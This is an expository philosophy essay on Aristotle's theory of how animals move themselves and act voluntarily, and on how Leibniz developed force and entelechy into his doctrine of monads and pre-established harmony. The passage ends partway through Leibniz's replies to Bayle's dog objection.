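Aristotle gives his positive account in *De Anima* III.10 and in *De Motu Animalium* (*On the Motion of Animals*), a treatise on how the soul moves the body. Klaus Corcilius explains the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025). Corcilius points out that earlier thinkers had an easier task, because they took the soul to be in motion already and only had to describe how it passed its motion on. Aristotle has to explain how something that does not move can cause motion.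 He does this by distinguishing three roles, which he also uses in *Physics* VIII to explain motion in general.

| Role | What fills it in an animal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmoved mover | Perceiving or thinking of something desirable and within reach | The duck sees food upstream |
| Moved mover | Desire, together with heating or cooling in the body | The duck wants the food, and its body warms |
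| Moved thing | The animal | The duck swims |

Suppose a hungry duck sees a patch of weed upstream. The weed is good for ducks, and on Aristotle's view animals take pleasure in perceiving what suits their nature and feel pain at what harms it. The pleasure brings desire, which in the body is a change of temperature, with heat when the object is pleasant and a chill when it is painful. The heat expands the *pneuma*, an airy substance that Aristotle believed all animals have near the heart. This expansion produces a mechanical force that pulls on the tendons and presses on the joints, while the heat changes the consistency of the flesh around the joints to prepare them for motion. The duck then kicks its legs and moves towards the weed.

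All this happens very fast. Aristotle compares it to the working of automatic puppets, and also to drawing a conclusion from two premises. A desire for something good serves as one premise, noticing that the thing is available here and now serves as the other, and the conclusion is the movement. Scholars call this the practical syllogism and have often read it as a description of deliberation, but Corcilius argues that it describes what triggers movement in any animal. A person who has to think about means and ends takes longer to arrive at something to pursue, but the same trigger then sets the body moving.

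Aristotle's physiology is obsolete, since there is no *pneuma* and perception does not happen in the heart. But the structure of his account does not depend on these details, and nerves and muscles could play the role he gave to heat and air.

For Coren, desire is the primary mover in the duck's soul, though it works together with *phantasia* (a capacity something like imagination) and practical thought. *Phantasia* forms an image from what the senses supply, and the faculty of desire then treats the image as something to pursue or avoid. Corcilius instead starts with the act of perceiving or thinking, and places desire second. *De Anima* III.10 favours Corcilius on the order, since Aristotle there describes what desires as moving something while itself in motion. But he also says that animals can move themselves insofar as they can desire, so a duck that saw the weed but didn't want it would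 stay where it was, which supports Coren's emphasis on desire.

Aristotle compares an animal to a city with good laws, where officials do their work out of habit without a king supervising each of them. The parts of an animal likewise do their work by nature once the process has started, so the soul does not have to supervise every step.

### Something to push against

A limb can push or pull only if something else stays still. When the duck kicks, its hip stays still relative to the swinging leg, though it travels upstream with the rest of the bird. Aristotle thinks the animal as a whole needs a resting point that is not relative in this way. This point has to support movements on both sides of the body at once, and he argues that no bodily part could do that. He therefore identifies it with the perceiving soul, which he places in the heart but which has no size of its own.

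This is also how Aristotle distinguishes the mover from the moved in an animal. The soul differs from the heart in what it is, but does not occupy a separate space. This account is hard to accept as mechanics, because a lever's need for a fulcrum does not show that an act of seeing could serve as one.

Aristotle also requires a point at rest outside the animal. A mouse that has fallen into pitch gets nowhere, because the pitch gives way as fast as the mouse pushes. Coope (2020), in *Animal and Celestial Motion*, thinks the important point is that the outside thing offers resistance and does not move along with the animal. It need not be strictly at rest, since birds fly in wind and water moves as a duck swims through it. This reading would explain Aristotle's example of a boat. Someone standing on the bank can easily push the boat off with a pole, but someone standing inside it and pushing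 on the mast can't move it at all. Even Boreas, the god of the north wind, could not move it by sitting on board and blowing into the sails.

Coope adds that the general claim is false. Boreas could drive the boat forward by hurling rocks off the back, even with no air for the rocks to push against, because each rock would push back on him when he threw it. Rockets work this way. In 1920 the *New York Times* made much the same mistake as Aristotle when it mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum. A weaker requirement still holds: a self-mover must be able to exert a force on something separable from itself.

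A duck swims by pushing against the water. Coope distinguishes a springboard of this kind from a mover. The duck needs the water to swim, but the water does not make it swim. So an animal can depend completely on its surroundings for support and still move itself.

### Food, air and the sight of the weed

However, the duck's surroundings also help start its movement. In VIII.2, Aristotle first replies to the objection from animals by pointing to motions that the environment has already started inside a resting animal. He is more specific in VIII.6, where he says that animals sleep while they digest food, then wake and move when the nourishment spreads through the body, "the first principle of this motion being thus originally derived from outside". He even says that animals do not strictly originate their own movement from place to place.

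This protects the eternity of motion, since no animal ever starts moving in a motionless world. But it seems to conflict with the previous chapter, where Aristotle ended the chain of stone, stick and hand with the man, who does not cause motion by being moved by something else. If food, air and visible objects set the man moving, the chain apparently continues beyond him.

*The Relationship of the Unmoved Mover and the Self-Mover* leaves animals the least independence. On its reading, which largely follows an earlier paper by Coope, Aristotle divides the self-mover into an unmoved part and a moved part, and holds that it needs outside stimuli before it can cause any motion. This need is one reason why no self-mover could be the ultimate source of motion in the universe. The reading is convincing as an account of what Aristotle is trying to prove in *Physics* VIII, but it does not settle whether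 a duck, though not the first cause of all motion, is the source of its own swimming.

Corcilius answers more directly that the weed moves the duck only insofar as the duck perceives it as something to pursue, and perceiving is an activity of the duck's soul. At the end of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle's discussion of movements that are not voluntary shows the difference between an origin of motion and a point that motion only passes through. When the heart pounds at the sight of something, whether or not the animal wants it to, a motion passes from the sense organs through the centre to the part that moves, and the centre is only "as if" an origin. In voluntary movement, what the animal perceives gives rise to a desire for it, and the whole animal moves. Digestion differs from both because it involves neither perception nor desire.

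On this account, a motion with causes outside the animal can still originate in it, depending on the route the motion takes. This explains well why the duck's swimming is its own doing and its pounding heart is not, although both may begin with the same glimpse of a fox. It doesn't show that the duck could have avoided having the desire. The weed also has to act on the duck's eyes before the duck can see it, so the soul, the "unmoved" mover, is not first in time. It is unmoved because it does not itself change when the animal perceives.

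Coren accepts the remaining dependence and argues that it is compatible with independence. While you read a page, you blink, breathe and digest, and you rely on the floor not giving way and on nobody knocking at the door. You control almost none of this, yet you are still the one reading. In Coren's view, the duck's position is similar. It depends on its breathing and digestion, on water that resists its feet, and on eyes and ears that work at a distance. Sea urchins and anemones have the capacities for self-motion only in an indeterminate way, and their movements are correspondingly less clearly directed.

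Coren also explains why it matters that a desire should cause the movement. An angry truck driver might want to run somebody over, then hit a pedestrian because of a moment's distraction and feel no remorse. She did not hit the pedestrian because she wanted to, even though she had wanted to run someone over. Coren suggests that we would blame her for the lack of remorse, but probably not for the collision. An inner state that merely matches an outcome does not make that outcome the agent's doing.

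Corcilius and Coren together give the better reading of Aristotle, because food and air explain why the duck is awake and able to swim, but not why it swims to the weed. To explain that, we have to mention what the duck perceives and wants, which we don't need to do for a rag moving in the same water. This reading requires Aristotle to give up any absolute beginning of motion inside the animal, which he seems willing to do.

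Aristotle argued that a stone does not move itself, since it cannot stop itself. But he also says that an animal with the right desire and perception moves straightaway unless something prevents it, as does air that is free to rise, so it is unclear why the animal can stop and the stone cannot. The difference must be that an animal has more than one desire and can perceive more than one thing. The sight of a fox on the bank can make a duck turn round, but nothing a stone encounters could give it a reason to stay up. Aristotle even counts an animal's staying put as an example of self-motion.

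### When an action is voluntary

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle applies this idea of an inner origin to praise and blame. In III.1, he defines voluntary action as action that originates in the agent and is done with knowledge of the circumstances. Each requirement excludes a kind of involuntary action.

The need for an inner origin excludes forced motion, such as that of the man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to it. Aristotle compares this with a captain who throws his cargo overboard because of a storm. Nobody would choose to do that in ordinary conditions, and Aristotle calls such actions mixed. But he thinks they are closer to voluntary ones, because the movement of the captain's limbs originates in him and he could have kept the cargo.

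Knowledge matters because a person can start a movement without knowing what they are doing. In a Greek story that Aristotle mentions, Merope nearly kills her son because she takes him for an enemy. She would have struck the blow herself, but killing her son would not have been voluntary. Aristotle calls an action done through ignorance involuntary only if the agent later regrets it, and otherwise "not voluntary". The ignorance must also concern particulars, such as who the person is or whether the weapon is loaded, but not knowing that murder is wrong is no excuse.

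Aristotle then considers a version of the environment objection, that pleasant and fine things force us to act because they are outside us and attract us. He replies that this would make every action forced, since everyone does everything for the sake of such things. He also finds it absurd to blame the attraction and not oneself for being easily caught by it, especially when one takes credit for good actions and blames pleasure for bad ones. This is the ethical counterpart of his point about the duck and the weed. An object of desire moves an agent only through the agent's own desire, so an action isn't forced just because its object is outside the agent.

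Aristotle holds that animals and children act voluntarily. He argues that actions done from anger or appetite can't be involuntary, since then no animal or child would ever act voluntarily. A duck swimming to some weed knows in its own way where the weed is, and it swims there because it wants to. But neither animals nor young children choose, in Aristotle's sense. Choice is a desire that results from deliberating about what is in one's power, and it requires reason. Adults too do many things voluntarily without choosing them, as when they act on the spur of the moment.

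Humans share the inner principle that makes an action voluntary with other animals, so Aristotle needs something more to explain why we hold only humans fully responsible. In *Nicomachean Ethics* III.5, he says that a man is the origin of his actions as he is the father of his children. He then considers the objection that people all pursue what seems good to them and cannot control how things seem. He answers that how things seem depends on a person's character, and that people are partly responsible for their characters because they formed them through actions they could have avoided. A man who has become unjust cannot stop being so just by wishing it, any more than he can call back a stone he has thrown, though it was once in his power not to throw it.

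## How did entelechy become Leibniz's name for a substance?

Leibniz learned his Aristotle from the scholastics, the university philosophers who had taught a Christian version of Aristotle's system since the thirteenth century. In *Physics* VIII, Aristotle had concluded that everything in motion has something that moves it. The scholastics held the stricter rule that this mover must be something other than the thing itself, which seems to leave no room for a thing that changes itself.

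Some scholastics still accepted self-change. John Duns Scotus (about 1266–1308) defended real self-change and counted both the choices of the will and the fall of a heavy body as examples. Aristotle had argued that anything that heated itself as a whole would have to be hot and not hot at once. Scotus replied that a cause needs only the power to produce a condition, not the condition itself, so a thing can lack a condition and still bring it about in itself without contradiction. Three centuries later, the Spanish philosopher Francisco Suárez thought that hot water, left to itself, makes itself cold again because of its form. Repo and Viljanen (2009), in *Leibniz on Force, Activity, and Passivity*, use his example to illustrate the common scholastic view that a thing's activity comes from its form.

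Leibniz therefore had predecessors, but he still needed a reason to bring back the forms that physicists had discarded. He found one in a mistake about motion.

### Two falling weights

In his mid-twenties, Leibniz published a theory of motion in which a body had only size, shape and position, plus a striving to move at the moment of impact. He explained what was wrong with it in his 1695 *Specimen Dynamicum* (*Essay in Dynamics*). Matter of that kind would not resist being moved, so a pea could knock away a cannonball without slowing down.

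By 1686 Leibniz also had a numerical argument. Descartes and his followers measured a moving body's force by its size times its speed, and they held that the world's total of this quantity never changes. Leibniz proposed to measure force by what a body can do before the force runs out. Suppose a weight of 1 falls 4 units and a weight of 4 falls 1 unit. Without friction, each gains just enough force to climb back to where it started. Lifting a weight of 1 by 4 units takes as much work as lifting a weight of 4 by 1 unit, so the two bodies must have gained equal force. But Galileo had shown that a falling body's speed grows with the square root of the distance fallen, so the final speeds are 2 and 1, and size times speed gives 2 for the first body and 4 for the second.

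| | Weight | Distance fallen | Final speed | Weight × speed | Weight × speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light body | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy body | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Descartes's measure gives the heavy body twice the force of the light one, although they can do the same work. Multiplying each body's mass by the square of its speed gives them equal force. Leibniz called this quantity living force, and it is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy.

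Leibniz also showed that Descartes's measure of force would make perpetual motion possible. Suppose a two-pound body falls one foot and reaches a speed of 1. By Descartes's measure, a one-pound body with a speed of 2 has the same force, so we could swap one for the other without gain or loss. But the one-pound body can climb four feet. Two pounds falling one foot would then have raised one pound by four feet, which takes twice the work the fall supplies, and we could gain more work each time we repeated the exchange.

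Leibniz concluded that the quantity nature conserves is an ability to produce effects, and that the laws of nature do not follow from size, shape and position alone. He inferred that bodies must contain something more. He added that it makes no difference whether we call this "form", "entelechy" or "force", provided we explain it through the concept of force.

Leibniz had another reason for thinking that force is more basic than motion. Motion takes time, so its parts never exist together, and he thought that a whole whose parts never coexist does not strictly exist. He concluded that all that is real in motion at any instant is a force striving for change. Without this force, he later argued, a moving body at a given instant would be no different from a body at rest.

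### What the physics leaves open

Leibniz was right about the falling weights, but his argument from them does not prove that bodies contain entelechies. Repo and Viljanen point out that his measure uses the same two quantities as Descartes's, mass and speed. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to attribute anything new to bodies. The idea behind the argument, that force is an ability to do work, might give such a reason.

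A constant total also doesn't show that each body is the source of its own share, since force could pass from one body to another in a collision, as most people would assume it does. Calling force "absolute", as Leibniz does in the *Essay in Dynamics*, raises another difficulty. He argues there that no observation could tell us which of several bodies in relative motion is really at rest. But a body's speed, and therefore the square of its speed, depends on what we treat as being at rest.

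Finally, the laws of motion are compatible with occasionalism, the view that God is the only real cause. On this view, when one ball hits another, the collision is merely the occasion on which God moves the second ball. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche was an occasionalist, yet he agreed with Leibniz that God had chosen the laws of nature because they were the best, as Rutherford notes in *Laws and Powers in Leibniz*. Leibniz needed a different kind of argument against occasionalism.

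### Can a past command move a stone?

Leibniz's *Nature Itself* (1698) is a reply to the German physicist Johann Christoph Sturm. Sturm held that things move as they do because of a law that God laid down once, and that God does not need to repeat the command. Leibniz asks whether the command changed the things themselves.

Suppose God ordered at the creation that a certain stone should fall at noon today. If the order did nothing to the stone, it can't make the stone fall now, because the order no longer exists. So either God must act again at noon, which Sturm denies, or the order left something lasting in the stone from which the fall follows. Leibniz thinks this lasting effect is what people ordinarily call a thing's nature, and that it is a form or force.

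This is a good argument against Sturm. Malebranche, however, could simply accept that God acts at noon, as at every other moment. Against that position, Leibniz argues that things without any lasting force would not be lasting things:

1. To be a substance is to have a force of acting and of being acted on.
2. If created things had no force that lasts, none of them would remain the same thing for any length of time.
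3. They would then be only passing states of the one thing that does last, namely God.
4. But that is the doctrine of Spinoza, who identified God with nature, and the occasionalists, as Christians, reject it.

An occasionalist would deny the first step. A follower of Descartes could say that a stone lasts because God keeps it in existence, and that it is a substance because it is extended, whether or not it does anything. Leibniz agrees that God keeps everything in existence, but he replies that if God's words "let there be" could produce a lasting thing, then God's blessing on living things could give them a lasting fruitfulness. This makes created force seem natural but does not show that things need it to exist.

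Leibniz also complained that occasionalism turns all of nature into a perpetual miracle, since it makes everything that happens exceed the powers of created things. Rutherford suspects that this begs the question. Malebranche distinguished natural events from miracles by whether God acts through general laws, and Leibniz rejected that distinction only because he already rejected the theory of causation behind it.

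Leibniz's appeal to experience may be more persuasive. We seem to produce our own thoughts and decisions, and if we don't, we are not free and God is responsible for the evil we do. Leibniz adds that if our minds have this kind of force, it would be strange if nothing else in nature did. But feeling that we produce a thought does not prove that we do, and the step from human minds to everything else relies on the assumption that nature is much the same throughout.

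### The hanging weight and the drawn bow

Leibniz had already published his account of this force. In 1693 the jurist Christian Thomasius publicly asked "What is substance?", and Leibniz replied in March 1694 with a three-page article, *De primae philosophiae emendatione et de notione substantiae* ("On the correction of first philosophy and on the notion of substance").

Leibniz contrasts active force with the active powers of the scholastics. A scholastic power, he says, is only a near possibility of acting, and it needs an outside stimulus to act. In *Sur l'avancement de la metaphysique reelle*, a French version he wrote the same year, he calls such a power dead, so to speak, until something excites it. Active force contains an "act or entelechy" and lies between the capacity to act and the action itself. It involves a striving, which Leibniz calls *conatus*, and it passes into action by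 itself once whatever is in the way is removed.

Leibniz's examples are a heavy body straining the rope it hangs from and a drawn bow. The body falls when the rope breaks, and the bow springs back when the archer lets go, without a further push. Even before the rope breaks, the body is active, because it is pulling on the rope.

In the *Essay in Dynamics*, Leibniz calls a force of this kind dead force because it is a tendency to move with no motion yet. (The scholastic power is dead in a different sense, because it lacks even the tendency.) Leibniz imagines a ball near the fixed end of a tube that is whirling in a circle. When the ball is released, it has at first only an infinitely small tendency to move outwards along the tube. As the tendency acts repeatedly, it builds up into a real outward speed. Living force arises in this way from countless repetitions of dead force, as when a falling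 body gathers the force with which it hits the ground.

Aristotle treated a stone's readiness to fall as only a source of undergoing motion, whereas Leibniz considered it already a kind of acting. Leibniz draws his contrast with the scholastics too sharply, however, because Suárez held that hot water needs no stimulus to cool once it is away from the fire.

The weight and the bow are also only illustrations. Leibniz thought that gravity and elasticity could be explained mechanically by the motion of the ether, a fine matter supposed to surround and penetrate bodies. But he held that the ultimate reason for motion is a force that God gave to every body at the creation. This force always produces some action, so no substance ever stops acting, and even a body that seems to be at rest is never completely at rest. One created substance does not give another its force, but only limits and directs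 a striving that the other already has.

### Primitive and derivative force

If every substance always has its force, Leibniz has to explain why bodies speed up and slow down. In the *Essay in Dynamics*, he distinguishes a substance's permanent force, which he calls primitive, from derivative force, which varies from moment to moment. He also distinguishes active forces from passive ones.

| | Active | Passive |
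|---|---|---|
| Primitive | The first entelechy, which corresponds to the soul or substantial form | What the scholastics called primary matter: the basic capacity to resist |
| Derivative | The force a body has in a particular motion or collision | The resistance a body offers in a particular case |

The scholastics used "substantial form" to mean the form that makes something a substance of a certain kind. Passive force is the resistance that prevents two bodies from occupying the same place and makes a body take some of the force of whatever sets it moving. The theory in which a pea could knock away a cannonball lacked this resistance.

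Leibniz compares derivative force to a shape and primitive force to extension. A circle marks out a limited part of space without adding anything to it. Similarly, the derivative force a ball has at this moment is a limited form of a primitive force that was there all along.

Physicists measure only derivative forces, and Leibniz insisted that they should not appeal to primitive ones. Saying that a body falls because of its form does not explain how fast it falls. Primitive force explains why there is any action and why the laws of mechanics hold.

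Leibniz held that a body acts from this inner source even in a collision. On his account, when one ball hits another, the second ball compresses and then springs back, driven away by its own elasticity. The first ball provides the occasion. Leibniz extends the point to everything that a body seems merely to undergo.

It is still hard to see how the two levels fit together. Ruiz Gómez (2015), in *Fuerza primitiva y fuerza derivativa en G. W. Leibniz. Modificación y limitación*, points out that Leibniz describes derivative force both as a modification of the primitive force in a substance and as something that belongs to phenomena and causes physical motion. Repo and Viljanen consider the suggestion that primitive force is related to derivative force as a general property is to a specific one, like having mass and having a mass of two pounds. They think this works fairly well for passive force,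 but it doesn't fit active force, because a primitive active force is supposed to make one substance different from every other, which a general property could not do.

### What kind of thing could have such a force?

In the account so far, an entelechy is something in a body. The word became Leibniz's name for a substance because he decided that no body is, strictly speaking, a single thing.

In a letter that Repo and Viljanen quote, Leibniz asks his correspondent to imagine two famous diamonds, one belonging to the Grand Duke and the other to the Great Mogul. We can call them a pair, but they are not one substance, and they wouldn't become one if we moved them closer together, let them touch or set them in the same ring. Leibniz thinks a block of marble is no more unified than the pair of diamonds, since it too consists of parts that happen to stay together. He holds that real unity requires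 something indivisible, and his model for it is what each of us calls "I".

For some years Leibniz looked for this unity in living things, which he understood in broadly Aristotelian terms as form and matter together. Strickland (2006), in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*, dates the change in Leibniz's view to around the mid-1690s. Matter is endlessly divisible, so nothing material could be an ultimate unit. From then on, Leibniz held that substances are souls or soul-like things without parts or size, which he eventually called monads, from the Greek for "unity". The entelechy, which had been one part of a composite, could now be the substance itself. Scholars disagree about how sudden or complete this change was.

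A thing without parts can't push or spin, so Leibniz had to explain what its activity could be. The Dutch physicist Burcher de Volder pressed him on this, complaining that he couldn't understand what a primitive force was. Leibniz answered that de Volder was trying to picture something that can only be understood. He said we should think of it as similar to the perception and appetite we find in ourselves, because nature is uniform and other simple substances can't be infinitely different from us.

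In sections 11 to 15 of the *Monadology* (1714), a short summary of his philosophy, Leibniz develops this into an account of how a simple substance, or monad, changes. Nothing external can change the inside of a simple substance, so its changes must come from an inner principle. These changes are gradual, so at every moment something in the monad changes and something stays the same. A monad must therefore have many features at once, although it has no parts. Leibniz uses "perception" for a passing state that represents many things in a single thing, and "appetition" for the inner activity that carries the monad from one perception to the next. Appetition doesn't always fully reach what it tends towards, but it always gets part of the way and arrives at new perceptions.

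Neither term implies consciousness. Leibniz thinks that we have countless perceptions we never notice, and that Descartes's followers were wrong to treat these as nothing. When he says that every substance perceives, he means that its inner states represent what is outside it, so a monad in a block of marble can perceive without having thoughts.

In section 18, Leibniz says that we could call all simple substances entelechies. He explains the name with a Greek phrase meaning that they "have what is complete", which uses the same two elements as Aristotle's word. He adds that their self-sufficiency makes them "sources of their internal actions, and, so to speak, incorporeal automata", in the translation that Rutherford quotes. An automaton is a machine that runs by itself, but these have no physical parts and, unlike a clock, never need winding.

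Leibniz made fun of people who explain a magnet's pull by saying it has a magnetic power, and Rutherford objects that a primitive force that produces whatever the substance does next seems no better. Leibniz replies that the force includes a law, the "law of the series", which fixes the order of all the substance's states. But as Rutherford points out, this law applies to only one substance, and only God could know it. It contains the substance's complete history but doesn't explain why one state leads to the next. Rutherford thinks the explanation has to come from the states themselves. Each perception comes with appetitions, which bring about the next perception in a regular way.

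### Is force an ability or an activity?

Interpreters also disagree about what sort of thing this force is. Many take it to be a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do in certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while safe on a shelf, because it would break if somebody dropped it.

Myrdal (2024), in *Leibniz and the Metaphysics of Powers*, quotes Robert Adams as an eloquent defender of this view. Adams argues that if the laws of nature are more than bare regularities and don't exist on their own, then something in the things themselves must make the regularities hold, most plausibly a power or tendency. The best text for Adams is probably the argument about God's command in *Nature Itself*, where Leibniz says that the command left things fit to carry it out. That fitness sounds very much like a disposition.

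Julia Jorati, whom Myrdal also discusses, thinks that Leibniz saw force as an unusual kind of disposition, one that acts without a trigger unless something blocks it. An ordinary disposition, such as the fragility of a glass, needs a trigger, such as a blow. Her best evidence is the 1694 passage where active force needs only the removal of an obstacle. On this reading, Leibniz objected to the scholastics' powers because they needed something else to trigger them.

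For Myrdal, force is an activity rather than a disposition. Like seeing or living in Aristotle's account, it is complete at every moment. His main evidence is a sentence from the *New System* (1695), where Leibniz writes that primitive forces contain not only the completion of a possibility but also "an original activity". In a letter of 1715, Leibniz still identified Aristotle's entelechy with "force or activity".

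Myrdal argues that only an activity fits everything Leibniz says. A disposition can exist without showing itself, as fragility does in a glass on a shelf. But Leibniz insists that some action always follows from force, and that an obstacle only keeps the force from fully achieving what it tends towards. Myrdal also doubts that Jorati's version would have troubled a scholastic, who already believed that in winter a birch still really has its power to grow.

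Myrdal traces Leibniz's interest in such a concept to mechanics. Aristotle's typical changes have an end point, as a sapling's growth does, but a body moving steadily in a straight line isn't heading for any particular place and stops only when something stops it. What keeps it moving is therefore better understood as an activity that is complete at every moment than as an ability directed at some final state. The body's tendency to go further then follows from its already being in motion. Myrdal applies the same idea to living things. On his reading of Leibniz, a cow's soul is her living itself, rather than something underneath it that makes her graze and digest.

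The texts are less clear than this suggests. Myrdal concedes that the crucial sentence in the *New System* is not entirely clear. Leibniz also places force between capacity and action, which is odd if force is already an activity. Myrdal answers that an action is spread out over time, whereas the activity is fully present throughout. Even Leibniz's early readers were divided. In *Wolff on Substance, Power, and Force*, Hamid (2024) argues that the German philosopher Christian Wolff took the constantly striving force to be something a substance has in addition to its powers, rather than a replacement for them.

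In 1694 Leibniz said that bodies never stop acting, even though they constantly obstruct each other. This favours Myrdal's account of primitive force. Jorati could explain the constant action of monads by saying that nothing outside a monad can block its force, but that explanation does not extend to bodies. The other readings do include the idea of a tendency, which Leibniz needed because an appetition is a tendency towards a perception that the monad does not yet have. He also told de Volder that derivative force is the present state insofar as it tends towards the next one. Myrdal treats these tendencies as aspects of the activity, which is a reasonable way to combine the two ideas, though Leibniz never says this explicitly.

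If Myrdal is right, a thing can be active without being independent. A cow is active throughout her life, but the grass and the weather still affect her. Leibniz went further and held that every substance causes all its own changes. It depends on God, but no other created thing contributes to what happens in it. He needed other arguments for that claim.

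## If nothing outside acts on a substance, why does it seem acted on?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Leibniz's view with a man called Troy, who feels pain when a hammer hits him on the head. On this view, an earlier state of Troy's own soul causes the pain, and neither the hammer nor the injury to his head does.

Leibniz thought that no created substance causes anything in another. God gives each substance its first state and can work miracles in it, but all its other states come from its own earlier ones. In the *New System*, Leibniz calls this "perfect spontaneity". He argues there that outside causes only seem to act on us, in reply to philosophers who had held that we only seem to be free.

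God's role is harder to limit than this suggests. Leibniz held that God keeps every substance in existence, and he accepted the traditional view that this amounts to creating it continually. If God is always creating a substance together with its states, there may be nothing left for the substance to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on Causation* cites David Scott, who doubts that Leibniz can avoid occasionalism here. Julia Jorati answers that God helps to produce whichever state the substance is already striving for. On her reading, God and the substance produce the state together, but only the substance explains why the state is the way it is. A substance is therefore the "sole source" of its states only among created things.

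### The complete concept

Leibniz's first route to the thesis starts from logic. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he argues roughly as follows:

1. A statement about a thing is true only if the concept of the thing already includes what the statement says about it.
2. Each individual substance therefore has a complete concept, which includes everything that will ever be true of it.
3. This concept expresses the substance's own nature.
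4. So everything that happens to a substance follows from its own nature.

Leibniz's example is Alexander the Great. We need historical records to find out whether Alexander died naturally or by poison, but God could tell just by considering the complete concept of Alexander.

The first step is plausible for a triangle, whose concept includes having three sides, but much less plausible for Alexander's victory over the Persian king Darius, which seems to be true of him because of what happened in a battle. The third step is also doubtful. Even if the complete concept of Alexander included his being poisoned, that would not show that nobody poisoned him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a complete concept to a blueprint that lists all of a substance's states, but a blueprint doesn't build the house. Malebranche could have agreed that God has a complete concept of Alexander and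 still held that God alone brings about everything in it.

Leibniz told the French theologian Antoine Arnauld that influence between substances would be useless, because each substance's own nature is enough to determine everything that happens to it. But this reasoning assumes that a substance's nature is enough, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

### No windows

In section 7 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz gives a second argument, which does not depend on a theory of truth. He considers two ways in which one thing might change another. It could rearrange the other thing's parts, but a monad has no parts. Or it could pass something across, such as some of its motion. The scholastics had explained perception in this second way. They thought that when someone looks at a red wall, a "sensible species", a kind of likeness of the wall's colour, travels from the wall into the person's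 senses. Leibniz finds this absurd, because a property can't detach from the thing it belongs to and move into something else. He concludes that monads "have no windows" through which anything could come in or go out.

The argument needs three premises: substances have no parts, properties can't pass from one substance to another, and the only ways to act on something are to rearrange its parts or pass properties to it. Leibniz applied the first premise only to true substances. He accepted that physicists could explain what bodies do by the parts they gain and lose, because he did not count a mass of matter as a substance. The second premise is fairly convincing.

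The third premise is the weakest. Nicholas Jolley and Tobias Flattery, both discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that Leibniz tends to treat transfer as the only possible account of interaction and doesn't look for a better one. Perhaps a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. If so, the hammer can cause Troy's pain even if nothing passes from the hammer to Troy.

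Leibniz's own theory also includes causes that transfer nothing. One perception in a soul brings about the next, although no parts move and no property passes from one thing to another. He could reply that both perceptions belong to the same substance, but then he would have to explain why a tendency in one substance can't have its result in another. His argument that properties can't travel between substances doesn't explain that.

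De Volder wasn't convinced either, and Leibniz gave him a different argument, which Flattery reconstructs. Two substances can interact only if they have the same basic nature, because otherwise their changes would not be of the same kind. Many critics of Descartes used this principle to deny that an unextended mind could move an extended body. Leibniz added that every substance has a different nature from every other, so no two can interact. But the differences between two monads are not much like those between a mind and a lump of matter. Leibniz himself compared the differences between human souls to those between two leaves or two eggs, which can differ in endless ways and still belong to one species.

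Leibniz also used physics to argue that the soul cannot act on the body. Descartes had apparently thought that the soul could change the direction of a motion in the body without changing the total quantity of motion. Leibniz replied that nature also conserves the total direction, so the soul would break a law of physics whether it changed the quantity of motion or its direction. This argument does not rule out the body acting on the soul, since a hammer blow could cause pain without breaking any law of motion.

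### Two clocks

If substances do not influence each other, Leibniz has to explain why Troy's pain comes just when the hammer lands. He does so with a comparison, in a short article of 1696 that Strickland translates. Two clocks might always show the same time for any of three reasons:

- They might influence each other. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had hung two pendulums from one piece of wood and found that vibrations in the wood brought them back into step even after someone disturbed them.
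- A skilled worker might keep correcting them.
- Their maker might have built both so accurately that they would agree from then on.

Leibniz compares the first arrangement to the ordinary belief that soul and body act on each other, and the second to occasionalism. The third is his own theory, pre-established harmony. God made the soul and the body so that each follows only its own laws but always matches the other. When Troy wants to raise his arm, the wish comes from an earlier state of his soul, and the arm rises because of an earlier state of his body.

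The French philosopher Pierre Bayle (1647–1706) pointed out that, on Leibniz's view, if God had destroyed Julius Caesar's soul the day after creating it, Caesar's body would still have gone to the Senate and spoken the same words. Leibniz accepted this and didn't find it odd, because he thought God could easily build a machine that does everything a servant does, at the right times, without understanding any of it.

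Leibniz argued for pre-established harmony by ruling out the other two options. He thought that real influence between substances is inconceivable and that occasionalism requires a perpetual miracle. The case for harmony is therefore no stronger than the case against influence, which depends on the doubtful premise that one substance can act on another only by transferring something to it.

The clocks are also misleading because they suggest that the body is a second substance alongside the soul, which Leibniz denied. Rutherford therefore thinks, in *Bayle's Dog and the Dynamics of the Soul*, that the theory makes most sense as a harmony between two sets of laws, one for changes in souls and one for changes in bodies. The clocks also don't represent each other, whereas a soul represents its body and, through its body, the whole universe.

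Spontaneity alone does not guarantee that the states of different substances agree. Leibniz admitted that God could have given each substance a series of states unrelated to those of the others. Each substance would then have been a separate world, rather like a private dream. He thought God had chosen harmony, and he offered the agreement of so many substances that never interact as a new proof of God's existence.

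### Bayle's dog

Bayle raised the best-known objection to this view in a note to his article on Rorarius in the *Dictionnaire historique et critique* (1697). *Leibniz's exchange of views with Bayle*, translated by Jonathan Bennett, contains the objection and Leibniz's replies.

Bayle imagines a hungry dog eating bread when someone hits it with a stick. It passes at once from pleasure to pain. Bayle can understand this if the blow causes the pain. But on Leibniz's theory, he argues, the dog's soul would have felt pain at that moment even if nobody had hit the dog and it had gone on eating, and even if the soul had been alone in the universe. Bayle can't see what series of inner events could lead to such a change.

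He had other objections to the soul's spontaneity:

- A soul that produces all its own states would have no reason to give itself pain.
- We don't know what we will feel in an hour. Something that doesn't know what it is going to produce seems to need an outside guide.
- A machine can do different things because its parts act on each other. But a soul has no parts, so if nothing interferes with it, it should always act in the same way.

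Bayle developed the last objection in the second edition of the dictionary (1702). He argued that just as an atom moving alone through empty space would keep going in a straight line forever, a soul whose first state was pleasure should go on feeling pleasure. He was willing to suppose that it might move to a related thought, for example from a tree with leaves and flowers to a tree with only leaves. But he couldn't understand how the infant Caesar's soul could pass, without outside help, from the sweetness of milk to the prick of a pin.

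### Leibniz's replies

Leibniz answered that the dog alone in the universe was only a fiction. If God destroyed everything except himself and the dog's soul, the soul would still have the same experiences, as if in a dream. But God only gave the soul a nature that would produce this pain because he foresaw that someone would hit the dog.

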